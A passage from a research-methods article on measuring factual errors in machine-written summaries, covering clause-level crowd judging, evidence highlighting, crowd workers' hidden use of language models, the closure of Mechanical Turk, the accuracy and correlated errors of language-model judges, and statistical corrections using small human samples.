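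Clause judgments take more work, but readers don't have to check every clause. When each reader judged a different random half of a summary's clauses, the scores ranked the summaries much as the full judgments did (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.78 and 0.89). The spread between readers rose by 30% to 40%, about what you would expect from halving the number of clauses. Judging only half the clauses is riskier when errors are rare, because a summary's only error may be in a clause that nobody checks.

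Splitting a sentence can also hide an error in the connection between its parts. Suppose a summary of the bridge article says, "Mayor Ruiz opposed the closure because work starts in May." The article supports both clauses, but not the causal link between them. Workers who judge each clause separately could approve both. Researchers who use clause judgments should also ask whether the summary connects the facts correctly.

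Judging summaries clause by clause is most useful when they are long. The BBC summaries average 24 words, or two or three clauses, so judging each clause isn't very different from judging the whole summary.

### Highlighting likely evidence

Highlighting the relevant part of the source should save workers time. *LongEval* tested this by planting errors in 50 clauses from human-written summaries of the stories and mixing them with 50 unaltered clauses. Freelancers judged all 100 with no highlights, with highlights chosen by software, or with highlights the researchers picked by hand.

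| Highlights | Accuracy | Kappa | Median seconds per clause | First five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Highlighting barely changed accuracy or overall time, and agreement was slightly lower with it, but it made the first few judgments much faster. The researchers think that readers later knew the story well enough to find the evidence themselves. A crowd worker who judges one sentence and then moves on to a new article never gets to know the text that well, so highlighting may save more time on Mechanical Turk than it did here. But news articles are much shorter than these stories, which averaged about 5,000 words, so workers have less text to search.

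Highlights can mislead workers when the evidence is somewhere else. The best software in the *LongEval* tests included the right sentence among its top three choices only 61% of the time. Some freelancers said the highlighted sentences left out important context, such as a character's name, and most had also searched the text for keywords. Suppose the bridge article says "Work starts in May" but later says the contractor has asked to delay the work until July. If a summary said that work will definitely start in May, the software would highlight the first statement, and a worker who read only that sentence would probably approve the summary.

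Invented details are harder to check, because no single passage can show that the source lacks them. To be sure that the article never gives the bridge's date, a worker has to read all of it. Highlighting makes these errors easy to miss, and since every worker sees the same highlights, the whole panel may miss the same error. *LongEval* recommends telling annotators to read the entire source first.

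### Workers who ask a language model

All these designs assume that the person who accepts a task also does the judging. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested this assumption for a writing task in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract into about 100 words. They then trained a program to tell older, human-written summaries from ones ChatGPT had written for the same task, and applied it to 46 of the workers' summaries.

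The program classified 21 of the 46 summaries as machine-written, or 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 61%. It gave 15 of them, or 33% of the total, at least a 98% probability of being machine-written. Keystroke records supported these results. Those 15 included ten of the 13 summaries in which workers had pasted text that barely overlapped with the abstract, and none of the five that workers had typed entirely by hand.

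More recent results from Mechanical Turk are worse. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the participant had copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, had pasted an answer to every open question, or had admitted it. They suspected 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk, even though everyone had an approval rate above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person.

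These figures come from tasks in which workers wrote text, and Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether those workers also used a model for multiple-choice questions. A worker who only has to click yes or no has less reason to use a model, but researchers are also less likely to notice if one is used. Asking workers to explain their answers used to expose careless ones, but a language model can now write a plausible explanation in seconds.

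Timing isn't a dependable sign of language-model use either. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of these, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and 28 of the 44 said unusually fast work was a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using language models took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although this difference could be due to chance.

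If several workers ask the same model, their answers are no longer independent. Suppose three members of a nine-person panel copy one model's verdict. This is the same as one worker casting three votes, so by the formula for unequal workloads, the panel is equivalent to only 5.4 independent workers. If eight of the nine copy the verdict, the panel is equivalent to 1.2. In that case, if the model misses the bridge's invented date, the summary will pass with at least eight votes.

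Agreement would probably rise at the same time. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a language model labelled the same texts very consistently across repeated runs, even with settings meant to encourage variety. Screening workers for agreement could therefore favour those who use the same model.

Discouraging workers from using language models reduces their use but doesn't eliminate it. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study on Prolific, estimated that 28% of workers used a language model when nothing discouraged it. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced this to 16%. Of 31 workers who had almost certainly used one, only 11 admitted it.

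Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27% may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts with copying disabled and bot checks in place, but still agreed less with human coders than the coders did with each other.

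For yes-or-no ratings, researchers can record whether workers copy text from the article or summary, since many would paste it into a chatbot. But this would miss workers who photograph the screen and wrongly flag those who copy a name to look it up.

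## What has replaced Mechanical Turk panels, and do the same rules apply?

Researchers can no longer repeat a Mechanical Turk study with the same pool of workers. Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and told existing users that the change wouldn't affect them. Less than a month later, news broke that the marketplace would close on 30 September. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) quotes the only explanation on the site, a banner that read "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close Amazon Mechanical Turk". According to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026), the site had been losing ground to newer companies that recruit people to help train AI models, such as Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor.

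Anyone who repeats an old Mechanical Turk study must now use a different crowd. If 100 summaries scored 88% on Mechanical Turk in 2020 and score 80% on Prolific today, the first score may have been due to chance, or the two crowds may differ in strictness. Filters such as Amazon's approval rate have no exact equivalent elsewhere. Researchers can still reanalyse individual ratings that others have published, or have experts read the same summaries. Those who need payment records from their own studies will have to save them by 28 January 2027, after which transaction histories will disappear, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

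Moving from Mechanical Turk to Prolific may be an improvement, since Xu and Malkin suspected far less use of language models on Prolific. But participants in their small survey did not have to find factual errors.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model as the judge instead of hiring crowds, often to save money, as *Real-World Summarization* (2025) notes. In Xia and colleagues' study of web browsers, GPT-5.5 split each news summary into sentences and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. To check 880 of these labels, two annotators first labelled 269 of the sentences independently and agreed on 87%. They settled their disagreements, and one of them labelled the rest. The model's labels matched the final human labels 94% of the time.

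That is about as high as the figure could be. Two people who are each right 93% of the time, and err independently, agree on about 87% of sentences, and even a perfect judge would agree with one of them only 93% of the time. But agreement was bound to be high on the many sentences that were plainly supported. At the contradiction rates the study found, 880 sentences would contain only about 20 contradictions, too few to measure precisely what share of them the model catches.

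Other researchers combine models and people. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model searched the DeFacto summaries for possible errors, and human annotators decided which ones were real. Of 500 summaries that the original workers had labelled consistent, 128 turned out to contain errors. This method gives annotators specific possible errors to judge, but it can't reveal errors that both the model and the original workers missed.

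Trained people working alone remain an option, though they don't always agree either. In *Real-World Summarization*, two people marked errors in the same summaries, and the overlap between their marks was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, even by the more lenient of two measures. GPT-4o's overlap with one of them was 0.19, though newer models may have closed the gap.

### How accurate the judges are

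The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 statements from 11 data sets, each with a source text and a human label. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported statements that it flags. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems scored about 79.5% in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, and the best single model scored 79.45%.

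In the notation used for workers, balanced accuracy is (s + 1 − f)/2, where s is the catch rate and f the false-flag rate. A judge that scores 79.5% therefore has an s − f of 0.59, and if its error rates are the same for both systems, it shrinks the gap between them to 59% of its true size. But an average over 11 data sets hides large differences. These are the rates for the two collections of news summaries:

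| Judge | CNN and Daily Mail: errors caught | CNN and Daily Mail: false flags | BBC: errors caught | BBC: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 58% | 5% | 85% | 35% |
| First model alone | 37% | 3% | 75% | 24% |
| Second model alone | 33% | 2% | 62% | 15% |

Two commercial models used alone missed about two-thirds of the labelled errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, no better than mediocre crowd workers. GauntletScore did better, partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time. The same judges caught more errors in the heavily paraphrased BBC summaries but also flagged many sound ones.

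These figures are rough because the CNN and Daily Mail set contains only 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33 of them, so the 95% Wilson interval for its catch rate runs from 45% to 70%. The labels are also public and may have been in the models' training data.

Mistakes in the human labels lower the scores further. AggreFact, the source of both news sets, took its labels from older annotation studies (*Averaging Bias*, 2026). These include Wang and colleagues' and Pagnoni and colleagues' collections, so some of today's judges' scores still depend on what Mechanical Turk workers noticed. Seo and colleagues' corrections changed at least 15 of 47 "unsupported" CNN and Daily Mail labels to "supported", so a perfect judge would have matched at most 32 of the original 47, for a balanced accuracy of no more than 84%. A judge that scores 76% on such labels may therefore be closer to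 perfect than it looks, or it may have learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes, and finding out which requires better labels.

### Ten calls aren't ten workers

A second call to a language model costs little, so researchers may be tempted to treat ten calls as a panel of ten. But the calls differ only in the randomness with which the model chooses its words. Let qᵢ be the probability that the judge approves summary i on any one call. *RAR²* (2026), a study of automatic grading, gives a decomposition from which the variance of the average of K calls follows:

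Var(average) = Var(qᵢ) + (average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))/K

Calling the judge more times shrinks only the second term. If the judge has a 10% chance of noticing the invented date of the Mill Street bridge on each call, a hundred calls will estimate that 10% quite precisely, but a majority vote will still approve the summary.

Even the gain in stability soon levels off as calls are added. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Raising this to 90% took about three calls, and 95% took 11. In a speech recognition study, *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), voting over three rounds raised the correlation between a judge's scores and people's from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds did no better overall.

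Making a model judge more consistent can also make it less accurate. *RAR²* reports that making the model always choose its most probable next word steadied its verdicts but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%. Rewriting the instructions may not fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer grading criteria made five judges agree more with one another but not with people.

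### Different models make the same mistakes

A panel of different models should do better than repeated calls to one, provided the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of texts, deciding whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

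effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Five judges already give about 2.0, and no number of judges with the same correlation could give more than 1/φ, or 2.6. (The denominator has the same form as the factor that made repeated ratings of one summary inefficient.)

On the main collection, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though researchers would need correct labels to know which member was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method also assumes independent errors, so it didn't help on the main collection, where it scored 70.7%.

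Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and some of the shared "errors" on those pairs may be reasonable answers. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Human panels aren't fully independent either. By the same measure, ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of e-commerce labels, found a similar average correlation of 0.36 across 21 combinations of models and prompts, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this panel outperformed every member, so a panel can help even when most of its votes are redundant.

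### A judge is a crowd of one

If one language model rates every summary, then J, the number of workers in the variance formula for crowd ratings, is 1. Any bias the model has toward one system's style remains in the comparison, no matter how many summaries it rates.

Large samples make this problem worse. Suppose that A and B are equally good, and that judges' preferences between them have a standard deviation of three points. One judge rates both systems on 3,000 articles and flags exactly one of the two summaries for 15% of them. An ordinary test uses a standard error of 0.7 points, so it will give a significant result about 65% of the time.

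*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that the choice of judge can greatly affect the results. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge. Three judges favored chatbots from their own provider more than the users did, and a fourth favored its own provider's chatbots less than the users did.

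Agreement from a second judge is a weaker check than it seems. Two low-cost judges from different providers each reached the same conclusion as users on 22 of 23 pairs of chatbots, and both were wrong about the same pair. A third judge was right on seven of the 14 pairs for which it gave a clear result. Requiring it to agree with one of the better judges left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion for the other 15 pairs. These were judgments of preference, which vary more from person to person than judgments of factual consistency, so judges may agree more about facts.

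### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Researchers can combine a judge's large sample with a small human one. Suppose the judge labels all N of a system's summaries, and trained readers label n of them, chosen at random. Let gᵢ be the judge's verdict and yᵢ the human label, with 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The estimated system score is

score = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)

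where the first sum covers all the summaries and the second only those with human labels. The second term measures how far the judge is off and removes the error. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use the same idea in regressions, and it belongs to a family of methods called prediction-powered inference.

For example, a judge approves 88.3% of 3,000 summaries. Readers check 200 of these and find that the judge wrongly flagged five sound summaries and approved two faulty ones. The readers' approval rate on the 200 is therefore (5 − 2)/200, or 1.5 points, higher than the judge's, so the corrected score is 89.8%. Unlike the other correction, this one doesn't require separate estimates of s and f.

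The variance of the corrected score is

Var(score) = V_y/N + V_d × (1/n − 1/N)

where V_y is the variance of the human labels and V_d the variance of the differences yᵢ − gᵢ. The first term is the variance if people had labelled everything. The second is the price of having them label only n summaries, and it depends on how often the judge disagrees with them. In the example, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 93%.

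The table compares three judges when N is 3,000, n is 200 and the true error rate is 10%. The middle judge has roughly GauntletScore's error rates on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The last column uses a weighted version explained below.

| Judge | Bias without correction | Standard error: 200 human labels alone | Standard error: corrected judge | Standard error: corrected with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
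| Catches 90%, falsely flags 3% | 1.7 points | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Catches 58%, falsely flags 5% | 0.3 points | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Catches 40%, falsely flags 15% | 7.5 points | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

With the middle judge, the 3,000 machine labels add almost no precision to the estimate from the 200 human ones. Having that judge label three million summaries instead would leave the standard error at 2.1 points. With the best judge, the same increase would reduce the standard error only from 1.42 to 1.35. The worst judge makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, because it adds more noise than information.

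Wang and Li saw this happen with real data when they estimated differences between groups of texts, such as how much more often hate speech appears on one platform than on another. On two of their three collections, the plain correction gave larger errors than the human labels alone, whichever of the three language models they used. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts reduced the plain correction's errors by 3% to 21%.

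Another remedy is to give the judge less weight when it is less informative:

score = (average human label) + λ × (judge's average on all N − judge's average on the n)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, divided by the variance of the verdicts. The variance of the estimate is then V_y × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N], where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. If r is 0.5, even an unlimited number of verdicts reduces this variance by only a quarter. Researchers have to estimate λ from the human sample, which makes the estimate slightly less precise when n is small.

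Han and Kim cite a more general limit on the savings, proved by Dorner and colleagues. When a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit will probably matter most for the newest summarizers, since few judges will be clearly better than they are.

To compare A and B, researchers should have people read both systems' summaries of the same randomly chosen articles, and apply the correction to the difference in scores on each article. This lets them measure any bias in the judge toward one system from the human sample. The correction can't remove the readers' mistakes, because it moves the score toward what the readers would have given if they had labelled every summary.

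### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to use a model's labels without correction must show that the model is good enough. They often compare how often the model agrees with the majority label to how often two people agree with each other, which favors the model. If three people and a model are each right 80% of the time and err independently, two of the people agree on 68% of the items, but the model agrees with the people's majority on 74%, because the majority is right more often than any one person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that such comparisons often make model judges seem to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree.

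Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a fairer comparison, which works like this:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, check how well that person's answer matches the remaining people's answers, and how well the model's does.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. A tie counts toward both shares.
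3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The test requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, though a margin of 0.1 often requires 100 to 150. For example, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) used three graduate students and 120 questions to justify its judge, which marked answers right or wrong. The judge won against two of the three students and passed the test.

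Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 against the SummEval experts' ratings. None passed overall without worked examples in the prompt. On individual aspects of quality, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. Adding four examples let two models pass overall.

When errors are rare, the basic test can be far too easy to pass. Suppose 8 of 100 summaries are faulty and three experts all flag exactly those eight. A judge that approves everything ties with each expert on 92 summaries and loses on eight, so it trails by eight points and passes, because the margin for experts is 20 points. Something similar may have affected the SummEval results. Of the six models, Mistral had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12) but the highest average share of items on which it did at least as well as a person (0.62). Calderon and colleagues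 attribute this partly to unbalanced labels and propose an adjusted version of the test. Researchers who study factual consistency should use that version, or include enough faulty summaries and separately report the share that the judge catches.

### Should researchers drop human panels?

The best argument for dropping crowd workers is sample size. Comparing systems that rarely make errors requires reading thousands of sentences, which a language model can do but few studies could afford to pay people to do. Models also don't tire of checking sound summaries, and the DeFacto results show that they can help find errors that workers overlooked. Untrained workers, who may use a chatbot themselves, offer little for their cost.

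But researchers can't tell a judge's catch rate, or whether it favors one system, from its verdicts alone. Adding more models doesn't solve either problem, because their errors overlap. Researchers can therefore drop the large untrained panel, but they still need trained people to carefully read a random sample of summaries from each system. If they can afford only 50 such summaries per system, the comparison will be imprecise however many the judge scores.

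Studies that replace people with models can also be hard to repeat. Hobbs and Hinson warn that companies can change or retire the commercial models their system depends on, which would make an exact rerun impossible. Researchers who publish their summaries and human labels at least let others test a new judge on the same material.
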